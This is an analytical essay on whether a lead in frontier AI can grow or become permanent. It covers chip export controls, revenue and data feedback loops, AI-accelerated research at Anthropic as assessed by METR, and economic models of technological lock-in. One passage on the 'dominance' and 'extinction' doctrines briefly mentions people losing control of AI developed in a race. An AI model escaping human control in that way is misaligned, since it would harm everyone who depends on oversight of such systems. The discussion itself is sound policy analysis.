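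The gap eventually closes on each kind of task, but it grows larger and peaks later on longer tasks. If buyers keep moving to longer tasks as AI improves, the leader may always seem far ahead, even though every test shows the follower catching up.

The original argument also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether the argument applies to systems that learn by trial and error or from other AI systems' output. Developers increasingly rely on these methods, so the formula for loss may be a poor guide to future leads.

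### Controls on exports of chips

American export controls on advanced chips assume that a rival with less compute will have weaker AI. For bounded abilities, the controls only delay the rival. If they cut its effective compute to a tenth, and that compute still grew 6-fold a year, it would return to its original level in about 15 months. That might be long enough to prepare defences. But some abilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, are dangerous as soon as a system has them. Once a rival has such a system, a larger lead does not in itself protect against it.

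When an ability has no upper limit, controls on a rival's compute can preserve a lead. A single cut that doesn't change the growth rate creates a constant lag, but controls that keep the rival's compute growing more slowly make the lag longer every year. If new algorithms work better at larger scale, the rival also gains less from each one because it has less compute.

Where rewards are positional, controls might matter even if the two sides' systems are almost equally good. The case for controls is strongest in long contests with little luck and no draws. It is much weaker if both sides play almost perfectly.

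A single field, such as cybersecurity, can involve all of these. A system's success rate at reproducing known software flaws cannot exceed 100 per cent, but the number of targets it can attack may have no practical limit, and its success against an active defender depends on how good the defender's system is. Controls could therefore only delay a rival's ability to exploit known flaws, while preserving the leader's advantage against defenders who respond.

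Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson conclude that limiting compute may not be enough to stop frontier abilities from spreading, and suggest that governments could also regulate data, algorithms and new research findings. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly. It is less certain about the longer run, since Chinese companies may smuggle chips, rent them through cloud services or buy better ones at home. It also notes that the gap in ability could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same, because frontier companies can use more of the best AI systems to speed up their research.

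## Whether a lead can feed its own growth

A company that stays ahead by outspending its rivals has to keep finding the money. In Payne's accelerating future, the lead itself would provide what the leader needs to pull further ahead, which economists call a feedback loop. A better model attracts more users, whose conversations can help improve it. It also earns more revenue, which pays for more compute, and it can do more of the research behind the next model.

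Rivals have users, revenue and AI researchers too, so a feedback loop can speed up everyone's progress without changing the gap. The gap grows only if the leader gets more from the loop than its rivals do.

### Users and data

People who use a chatbot show its developer what they want, which answers they reject and where the model fails. The developer can train the next model on these examples. But it learns less from later conversations than from early ones, because most of them resemble examples it already has. For instance, if a developer estimates how often users prefer short answers to long ones, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A company with four times as many users as its rival therefore gets an estimate only twice as precise, and the rival's estimate may already be good enough.

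Trailing companies can also pay experts to write training examples, or have other models generate them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, so outsiders cannot tell how much users contribute. They cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, including better filtering of training text and expensive data for post-training. A company can have either without having the most users.

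Having many users has not been enough to keep a company in first place. ChatGPT gave OpenAI an early lead in users, but an Anthropic model still overtook GPT-4 in March 2024.

### Revenue and compute

Training a model costs the same however many people use it. A developer with 20 million customers can recover the cost of a $1 billion training run by charging each $50, while one with 5 million has to charge $200. The larger company can therefore undercut its rival or spend more on the next model, which pushes the market towards a few big developers. But customers can switch to another model, and many will settle for a cheaper one that is nearly as good.

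Followers can also spend investors' money. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with exceptions such as Anthropic, but note that outside investment funds most of their spending. A company that has lost first place can keep buying chips as long as investors expect it to recover.

Money is unlikely to follow the top-ranked model closely, because first place has changed hands about every seven weeks, much faster than anyone can build a data centre. Revenue probably does more to separate the leading group from everyone else than to keep any one company in first place, as the far greater compute Anthropic has than MiniMax and Zhipu AI suggests.

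We can roughly estimate this loop's strength. About 15 per cent more training compute adds one point to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on the figures Cunningham and colleagues use. If each extra point also brought in 15 per cent more revenue, and the company spent all of it on compute, every point gained would pay for another. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best public score rose by about 15 points a year. If revenue tripled in a year at that pace, it grew by 7 or 8 per cent per point, about half of what the loop would need to sustain itself.

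This calculation attributes all the growth in revenue to better models, although some of it surely came from customers who were slow to adopt AI. It is also an industry average, and a single company's revenue might depend much more on being first. Cunningham and colleagues say they lack credible estimates of how financing responds to capability.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In the research loop, AI systems help find better algorithms. These produce a more capable model from the same compute, and that model is better at research.

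Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that this loop could sustain itself once AI can do all the research on AI software. For that to happen, each doubling of the total research done so far must more than double the software's efficiency. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If their work then more than doubles the software's efficiency, progress speeds up even without new chips.

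Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and that the pace of research is proportional to the number of AI researchers. Later doublings then take the following times:

| Gain in efficiency from doubling research input | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 2-fold | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4-fold | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

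In the last row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. Software must reach some limit before then, so Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, extended the analysis to model how far software is from its effective limits. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that, on preliminary evidence, software alone could drive an explosion, and that governments should urgently prepare for one.

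Today's AI does only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. They estimate that 15 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds about one ECI point. So the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. The engineers very likely overestimated the benefit, and research needs more than their labour. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration,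 but appear to be getting stronger.

A loop below the threshold can still enlarge a lead. At 9 per cent, an extra point of capability eventually produces about 0.6 of another point, which produces about 0.3 more, and so on. If a discovery put one developer a point ahead and nobody copied it, its lead would grow to 2.4 points and then stop growing.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The calculation assumes their efficiency triples every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. If that is right, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent is enough. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the threefold a year that the calculation assumes, each unit of effort is achieving less, and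 the threshold is higher.

The loops' strengths also add together, and in this model acceleration sustains itself when the total exceeds 1. The research loop contributes about 0.6 and the revenue loop, on the estimate above, about 0.5. Both numbers are probably too high, and it takes a long time to turn revenue into working data centres. Still, the two loops together might sustain acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues leave this possibility for future work.

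### Experiments, chips and human reviewers

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. An AI that has ten times as many ideas as a human team can't test ten times as many without more chips or smaller experiments. Economists have tried to measure how well extra researchers can substitute for extra experiments, but the results are inconclusive. If extra researchers are a poor substitute, the research loop will mostly benefit whoever has the most chips.

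Human work can slow the loop too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, people's capacity to review it became the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the steps nobody has speeded up limit how fast the whole process can go. If AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job is done 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80 per cent instantly, the job would be done only five times as fast.

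Some improvements also have a limit. If code uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, AI can at most double what the chip does. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up and then slows. They also think AI will accelerate most in fields where a computer can check the results easily, such as programming and mathematics. A country could then gain an enormous lead in writing software and a much smaller one in planning a military campaign, where nobody can check the answer before the fighting starts.

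### Why the shape of growth matters

Suppose a follower repeats the leader's progress exactly two months later. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always 2^(2/4), or about 1.41, times as capable as the follower.

If growth accelerates, the same two months can be worth less or far more. Let the leader's capability be proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the time in months and T is the date at which the formula becomes infinite. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is then

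(T − t + 2) / (T − t)

| Time before T | Ratio if capability doubles every four months | Ratio if capability grows as 1/(T − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 2 months | 1.41 | 2 |
| 6 days | 1.41 | 11 |

If growth accelerates, the lead looks negligible for years and then becomes enormous in the last few weeks, so rivals watching the ratio would have little warning.

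No real system becomes infinitely capable, so growth has to slow before T. Suppose capability can't exceed ten times the leader's level at 24 months before T. The leader reaches this limit 2.4 months before T, when it is 1.8 times as capable as the follower, and the follower catches up two months later. If the limit is 100 times the starting level, the leader's advantage peaks at about 9 to 1 and stays above 2 to 1 for about three and a half months, but the follower still catches up two months after the leader reaches the limit. A very large lead may therefore be temporary, unless the leader uses it to stop the follower.

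*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a less extreme acceleration, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the pace of research. With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. A company that devotes half its compute to research covers the distance in 18 months, taking about 15 months for the first half and about three for the second.

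A follower two months behind on this path would trail by about 8 per cent of the total distance after a year and by 40 per cent when the leader finished. A company with the same compute that devoted only a quarter of it to research would take 22.1 months, just four months longer than the leader, but would have covered only 44 per cent of the distance when the leader finished. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates from data.

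These examples all assume that each company accelerates because of its own models. If companies use research tools that anyone can buy, they all accelerate at the same time. A follower might be two months, or 2.5 ECI points, behind a leader that gains 15 points a year. If both double their pace on the same day, the gap stays at 2.5 points and the lag falls to one month. If each doubles its pace only when its own models reach a certain level, the lag stays at two months and the gap grows to 5 points. So a leader that wants to pull away has good reason to keep its best research models to itself.

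### The evidence from inside Anthropic

Public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI research, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because a short program can be better than a long one. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

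In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, developed by Epoch AI, as running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area.

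Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also finds no commonly agreed way to measure the automation of AI research.

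A larger share of the work does not translate directly into faster progress. If the work Claude led took no time and everything else went at its old speed, Anthropic's research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from work in which Claude collaborates, or from something other than AI.

AP (2026) summarised METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as showing that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR compared recent progress with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating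 further. In September, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The estimate also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

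A doubling of pace also does not show that the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that needs no growth in chips or human staff, and AI companies have been adding both rapidly. METR's report is still a reason to give less weight to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9 per cent, which averages over a period when AI was much less useful for research than it is now.

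The assessment covers one company, so it also cannot show whether the gap between companies is growing. A developer that progressed twice as fast as its rivals for 11 months would gain more than ten ECI points on them. But in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI may have accelerated by a similar amount, Anthropic's gains may be mostly in unreleased models, or METR's estimate may be too high. Anthropic told METR it had removed information that could "accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes rivals could use some of what it has learned.

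### The case that a small lead becomes insurmountable

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power. Supporters of this doctrine expect AI to take over most or all AI research, so that human ability no longer limits the pace. Progress would then depend on how good the best available AI is at research. Whoever has the best AI would improve it fastest, so the gap could only grow, at an increasing rate. If chips or energy ran short, AI could help to design better chips and produce them faster. On this view, even a small lead when AI takes over the research would be impossible to overcome.

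Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues cite, thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if progress speeds up enough. Anthropic predicted in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those models now exist, but in November 2026 OpenAI and Google were still close behind Anthropic on public tests. A supporter of this view could fairly reply that nobody has crossed the threshold yet, since even Anthropic reports no fully autonomous research.

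The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the gap can only grow. The follower crosses the same threshold a little later and then accelerates too. If both companies run into the same limits, the gap eventually closes, as in the examples above. The lead lasts only if AI keeps improving for a very long time or the leader gets something the follower can't, such as most of the world's chips. Even a very capable AI would need time to build factories and power stations, and people can obstruct their construction. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

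Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separates the assumptions behind the doctrine, which include that AI can accelerate AI research and that the leader can maintain its lead indefinitely. The evidence from 2026 supports the first much better than the second. He still considers it plausible that AI will at some point become capable enough for a leader to make its advantage permanent.

The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control what it builds. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", which expects similarly fast progress but predicts that people will lose control of the AI. Anyone who takes that danger seriously would want to stop and test each new system, but a company with a two-month lead can stop for only two months before its rival catches up.

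Gan shows how belief in a decisive lead can make this worse. In the model, three companies competing for a commercial prize finish in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule on how much compute they devote to research. Most of the pressure to hurry comes from the prize for being ahead. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

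## How an early success can shut out a better alternative

A lead does not have to grow to become permanent. In the other future that Payne sketched, a design that is only locally best holds back better ones. Biologists, economists and organisational researchers have studied two ways this can happen. Designers who improve an existing design in small steps may never reach a better one that is very different. Users may also keep choosing a design because so many others already have.

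### Stuck on a local optimum

Imagine an engineer tuning a machine with three switches, each set to 0 or 1. The setting 000 scores 0.6, 111 scores 0.9, and the other six settings all score 0.5. The engineer starts at 000, changes one switch at a time, and keeps a change only if the score goes up. Changing any one switch lowers the score to 0.5, so the engineer stays at 000, a local optimum, and never reaches 111.

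The engineer's starting point determines which design the search reaches. From a setting with a single 1, such as 100, the only improvement leads to 000, and from a setting with two 1s, such as 110, the only improvement leads to 111. Four of the eight starting points therefore lead to the best design and four to the inferior one. An engineer who happened to start at 110 would look much more talented than a colleague who started at 100, though both followed the same rule.

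The engineer could escape from 000 by accepting two disappointing results in a row, or by changing all three switches at once. This is easy when there are only seven other settings to test. But 30 switches have more than a billion settings, and an engineer willing to accept worse results would not know which ones to accept.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman generalised this kind of problem in what he called the NK model. A design has N parts, each in state 0 or 1, and what each part contributes depends on its own state and on the states of K other parts. The model draws these contributions at random and averages them to get the design's score. If K is 0, the engineer can improve each part separately and always reaches the best design. If K is N − 1, changing any part alters every contribution, so the scores of neighbouring designs are unrelated. A design is then a local optimum if it happens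 to score higher than all N of its neighbours, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). With 2^N designs in all, the expected number of local optima is

2^N / (N + 1)

This comes to 2 for three parts, about 93 for ten and about 50,000 for twenty. The more the parts of a design depend on one another, the more likely step-by-step improvement is to end at a mediocre design.

Daniel Levinthal's *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997) applied the idea to organisations. In his model, an organisation's form at its founding had a lasting effect on its later form, because the starting point influenced which peak it found. When the environment changed, organisations with tightly coupled parts often failed. A successful "reorientation" was strongly associated with survival for these organisations, but not for loosely coupled ones, which could adapt locally. An air force whose aircraft, software, training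 and doctrine all suit one another is tightly coupled. It may fight very well with what it has, but replacing any one part may make it fight worse.

### How success discourages experiment

An engineer who knows about local optima can still have good reasons to stay at one. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploration (trying new things) from exploitation (refining and using what already works). Exploitation usually brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that learns from its results tends to refine its current methods faster than it looks for new ones. March considered this effective in the short run but self-destructive in the long run.

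In one of his models, the members of an organisation learn from a shared code of beliefs, while the code shifts towards the beliefs of members who are more accurate than it is. If members adopt the code quickly, they soon all believe the same things, and nobody is left to correct their shared mistakes. Slow learners keep their own beliefs for longer, so the organisation's beliefs end up more accurate.

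Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, called a related problem the "competency trap". An organisation gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it practises that procedure more and never gains enough experience with a better one to make it worth using. Suppose a team takes 10 hours per job with its usual method. A new method takes 14 hours at first, but practice would bring this down steadily to 8 hours over 50 jobs. The team would lose about 50 hours while learning and then save 2 hours on each job, so it would make up the lost time after about 75 jobs in total. A manager who compares the two methods after a week, or who has to meet a monthly target, will go back to the old one.

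March's article also contains a reason to doubt that a race for first place always stifles experiment. When many compete and only the best wins, an unusually good result matters more than a good average. Suppose all competitors' results follow the same bell curve, and one competitor can choose between two strategies. Refining its method would raise its average by half a standard deviation and halve the variation in its results. Trying something new would leave its average unchanged and double the variation. Against a single rival, refinement wins 67 per cent of the time and experiment 50 per cent. Against nine, refinement wins only 10 per cent of the time and experiment 24 per cent.

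Positional rewards can therefore push competitors to experiment, provided there are enough competitors and a failed experiment doesn't ruin anyone. Neither condition is likely to hold in a contest between two great powers.

### Whether neural networks get stuck in training

Training a neural network is also a search by small steps. Payne's remark could therefore apply literally to a trained system, whose weights might have settled on a poor local optimum. Because the goal of training is to minimize error, researchers picture valleys instead of peaks and speak of local minima.

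The machine with three switches is misleading here. A point is a local minimum only if the surface rises in every direction around it. If the surface rises in some directions and falls in others, the point is a saddle point, like the middle of a horse's saddle, and training can continue downhill. If each direction at a level point were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the rest, then with 20 directions only about one level point in a million would be a minimum. A large language model has billions of weights, each adding a direction, so minima would be far rarer.

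This is only an intuition, because the directions on a real error surface aren't independent. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin et al., 2014) supported it with results from statistical physics and with experiments, and argued that saddle points cause more difficulty than poor local minima. A saddle point can be surrounded by a high plateau, where training slows so much that it appears to have reached a minimum.

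Mathematicians have proved parts of this picture for simplified networks. Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) shows that in deep linear networks, under certain conditions on the data, every local minimum is as good as the best one. But a linear network with many layers can only do what a single layer could, so such networks aren't used for practical systems. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) shows that more realistic networks have inferior local minima, however wide their layers. If the layers are wide enough and none forms a bottleneck, though, training can in principle escape any of these minima without first increasing the error.

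It is less clear how far this applies to working systems. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) treats it as an open question whether saddle points or local minima are the more serious problem. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) notes that networks trained in practice have no formal guarantees, yet routinely give excellent results. Engineers rarely worry about whether they have found the true minimum. On balance, weights stuck at a bad local minimum seem unlikely to be how an inferior AI comes to dominate.

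Payne's remark is more convincing when we apply it to a research programme stuck on one kind of design. Ordinary training changes a network's weights but not the arrangement of its layers, so it can find the best version of one design without comparing it with another.

Research may have many dimensions too. Some evolutionary biologists argue that when an organism can vary in very many ways, ridges connect most of the peaks, and a population can drift from one to another without losing fitness. Researchers might find similar ridges between designs. But a training procedure can calculate the slope of the error surface in every direction at once, whereas a laboratory has to build a new design to find out how well it works. Because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a laboratory will try very few directions on a large scale.

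### Arthur's model of two technologies

People may choose a popular design over a better one, even if they know the better one exists. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this in the early 1980s. In 1890 Alfred Marshall had speculated that when several firms benefit from growing, the market would go to whichever "first gets a good start". According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Arthur's contribution was to treat the growth of such a market as a process subject to random events, which may favour one firm or another.

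*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) contains the best-known version of this argument. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People adopt one or the other when their old equipment wears out, at unpredictable times, and then keep what they chose. Half of the adopters are of one kind, R, and half are of another, S. Before anyone has adopted either technology, R-adopters prefer A and S-adopters prefer B.

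Both technologies have increasing returns, which means that each becomes more attractive the more people have already adopted it. Engineers may learn from experience how to improve it, as they did with supersonic aircraft. Users may also benefit directly from one another. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railways, for which a track gauge is more valuable if more connecting lines use it. If nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology, the next adopter receives the following payoff:

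| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here aR is larger than bR, and bS is larger than aS. The positive numbers r and s measure how much each earlier adoption is worth.

At first everyone follows their own preference. A's lead in adopters, nA − nB, goes up by one whenever an R-adopter arrives and down by one whenever an S-adopter does, as if somebody were tossing a coin. But an S-adopter will switch to A once

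nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s

From then on both kinds of adopter choose A, so its lead grows with every arrival. In the same way, B takes the whole market once its own lead exceeds (aR − bR)/r. Arthur calls these thresholds absorbing barriers, because the process cannot leave once it has reached one. Economists say the market is then locked in.

Suppose that each adopter initially gets a payoff of 20 from their preferred technology and 10 from the other, and that each earlier adoption of a technology adds 1 to its payoff. The market locks in when either technology is 11 adopters ahead. This takes 121 adopters on average, when the winner might have 66 users and the loser 55. Each technology wins half the time. Someone who arrives years later and finds that everybody uses A will naturally look for a reason why A was better, even though the two technologies were equally good.

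The better technology can also lose. Suppose R-adopters gain 30 more from A than from B, while S-adopters gain only 10 more from B than from A. If everyone has to end up with the same technology, A is better for the group. The lead behaves like a player's fortune in the gambler's ruin, with the barrier at which B wins three times as far away as the barrier at which A wins. A therefore wins about three times in four, and B about once in four.

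The better alternative can lose even without luck. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a 1983 working paper, Arthur also considered adopters who are all alike. Suppose A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with each adoption, while B's starts at 9 and rises by 3. The first person chooses A, which raises its payoff to 11 and leaves B's at 9. The second person therefore chooses A too, as does everyone after that. In this case A's small initial lead decides the whole outcome, even though A is worth 20 after ten adoptions and B would have been worth 39.

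After lock-in, small subsidies no longer change which technology people adopt. In the example with 121 adopters, once A is 50 users ahead, a government would have to offer an S-adopter more than 40 to choose B and an R-adopter more than 60. Each new user of A raises both amounts by 1.

Arthur's model also shows when lock-in does not happen. If a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, newcomers turn to the less popular alternative and the two share the market. Hydroelectric power becomes less attractive in this way because engineers use the best dam sites first. Two technologies can also share the market if the gains from adoption eventually run out. The model's lock-in result depends on gains from adoption that keep growing, adopters who can't delay their choice, and technologies that nobody owns.

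### Keyboards and reactors

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, named after the first letters of its top row. Christopher Sholes, who developed an early typewriter, found that its type bars jammed when the letters were in alphabetical order. According to Arthur, Sholes switched in 1873 to QWERTY, a layout that made the bars for most words come up from different directions. Later typewriters no longer jammed in this way. In 1932 August Dvorak introduced a layout that reportedly let people type 35 per cent faster, but few people ever used it.

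David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the spread of touch typing had locked the market into the QWERTY keyboard. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase for employers, and each new machine made QWERTY a better layout to learn. Retraining was also expensive, so past choices were hard to reverse. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, an online notebook, explains how lock-in can last even when everyone acts sensibly. Unless the future gain from a better technology exceeds the cost of switching, each user does best to keep the existing one as long as the others do, even if all of them would be better off with the alternative.

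Lock-in can happen with nuclear reactors, which cost billions, as well as with simple technologies like keyboards. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow down the neutrons, won instead, for reasons that had little to do with the technology itself. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traced their success largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and developed it heavily for submarines. When a civilian market emerged, light water had a long head start, and its rivals never caught up, although many people considered them better.

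This case is closer to Payne's subject than the keyboard example is, because a single military customer with unusual needs set the direction for a whole industry. It is less clear that the industry chose badly, since nobody knows how well the alternatives would have performed with the same amount of development. Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors into the 1980s without showing that they were cheaper.

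The same uncertainty affects most claims of this kind, because technologies abandoned early leave behind estimates but very little performance data. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have been preferable to petrol cars if engineers had developed them properly, and cited a 1970 study for NASA which concluded that a steam engine could match an ordinary car's weight and fuel cost. He also advised caution about engineering claims.

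### Whether lock-in does any harm

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed these examples for more than thirty years. In "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), they re-examined the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard. Much of it came from a wartime US Navy study in which Dvorak himself probably took part. A 1956 government study retrained one group of typists on Dvorak's layout, gave another group extra practice on QWERTY, and found no advantage in switching. In *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (2013), they add that theories of lock-in influenced antitrust cases, most famously the one against Microsoft.

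They also questioned what people mean by lock-in. Economists use the term path dependence for any outcome that depends on the order of earlier events, but *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1995) distinguishes three cases. In the first, earlier events determine which of several equally good outcomes occurs. For example, the hand of a fifteenth-century clock in Florence cathedral turns anticlockwise, and nobody would be worse off if all clocks did the same. In the second, people make a sensible choice on the information they have, but regret it later, when it has become costly to change. In the third, which Margolis and Liebowitz call a remediable error, people fail to use a feasible arrangement that would have produced a better outcome at the time. They accept that the first two cases are common, but think the third requires very implausible assumptions.

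They have a good argument for this. Somebody could usually have made money by preventing the error. In the earlier example, identical adopters chose A at 10 over B at 9. A company that owned B and understood how fast it would improve could have paid the first adopter slightly more than 1 to choose it. The next adopter would then have compared B at 12 with A at 10 and chosen B without any payment. Margolis and Liebowitz also discuss the market for video recorders, in which Sony's Betamax came first but lost to VHS because customers wanted its longer-playing tapes.

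Experiments have also supported those who doubt the danger of lock-in. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 laboratory study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found that the market never stayed with an inferior product. They knew of few examples from real markets either, and concluded that the danger was mostly theoretical. The result shows that people can coordinate on a better product when changing is easy. But lock-in is supposed to come from the cost of undoing past investments, and a laboratory can hardly reproduce an industry that has spent decades building factories and training staff around one technology.

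David replied that path dependence describes how an outcome came about and need not imply that the outcome is inefficient. Later work on the keyboard tends to support both sides on different points. In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), Kay used probability theory and computer searches to test stories about QWERTY, and found strong support for the view that specific historical circumstances shaped it. But in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), Kay found that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to the problems their designers faced. In *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (2025), Galbraith and Kay still complained that David's article had left many people with lasting misconceptions about the keyboard.

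The history of railway gauges also fits neither camp fully. *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010) quotes a review of Douglas Puffert's book on the subject. It found that railway builders lacked perfect foresight, but understood that each adoption of a gauge encourages more, and tried to lock in the one they preferred. It remains uncertain whether they ended up with an efficient gauge.

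Most of this dispute is about whether markets fail and whether governments could do better, but Payne's claim doesn't depend on either question. If every state sensibly adopts the AI that works best today and a superior approach goes undeveloped as a result, the inferior approach has shut it out, even if nobody made a correctable mistake. Margolis and Liebowitz's objection matters more when somebody proposes a remedy, because a government that funds the neglected approach has to know something that everyone else has missed.

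Margolis and Liebowitz's evidence also comes from private markets, and they wrote in a 1998 entry for a dictionary of economics and law that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Their best argument is weakest for defence purchases and for research methods that anyone can copy. A defence ministry often buys from one supplier, can't easily try out its purchases in war, and faces no competitor that could take over its business by choosing better. A research method that anyone can copy has no owner who would profit from subsidising it.

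### A challenger that improves faster

Limited search and self-reinforcing adoption can combine through the way people hand out money. Suppose that an established approach performs at 100 on some scale and improves by 20 per cent a year. A new approach performs at only 40 but improves by 50 per cent a year, as long as somebody pays for the work. After t years, the challenger's level as a share of the incumbent's is

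0.4 × (1.5 / 1.2)^t = 0.4 × 1.25^t

This reaches 1 after ln 2.5 / ln 1.25 years, or about 4.1.

| Year | Incumbent | Challenger with funding | Share of incumbent's level | Share without funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 144 | 90 | 63% | 28% |
| 3 | 173 | 135 | 78% | 23% |
| 4 | 207 | 203 | 98% | 19% |
| 5 | 249 | 304 | 122% | 16% |

Now suppose that funders only support approaches that already reach half the leader's level. This is a reasonable way to avoid wasting money, since many ideas at 40 are hopeless. The challenger gets nothing and stays at 40 while the incumbent improves. A year later the challenger has fallen to 33 per cent of the leader's level, so the funders' decision seems wiser each time they review it. Half the leader's level acts like one of Arthur's barriers, because a challenger above it gains ground every year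 while one below it falls further behind.

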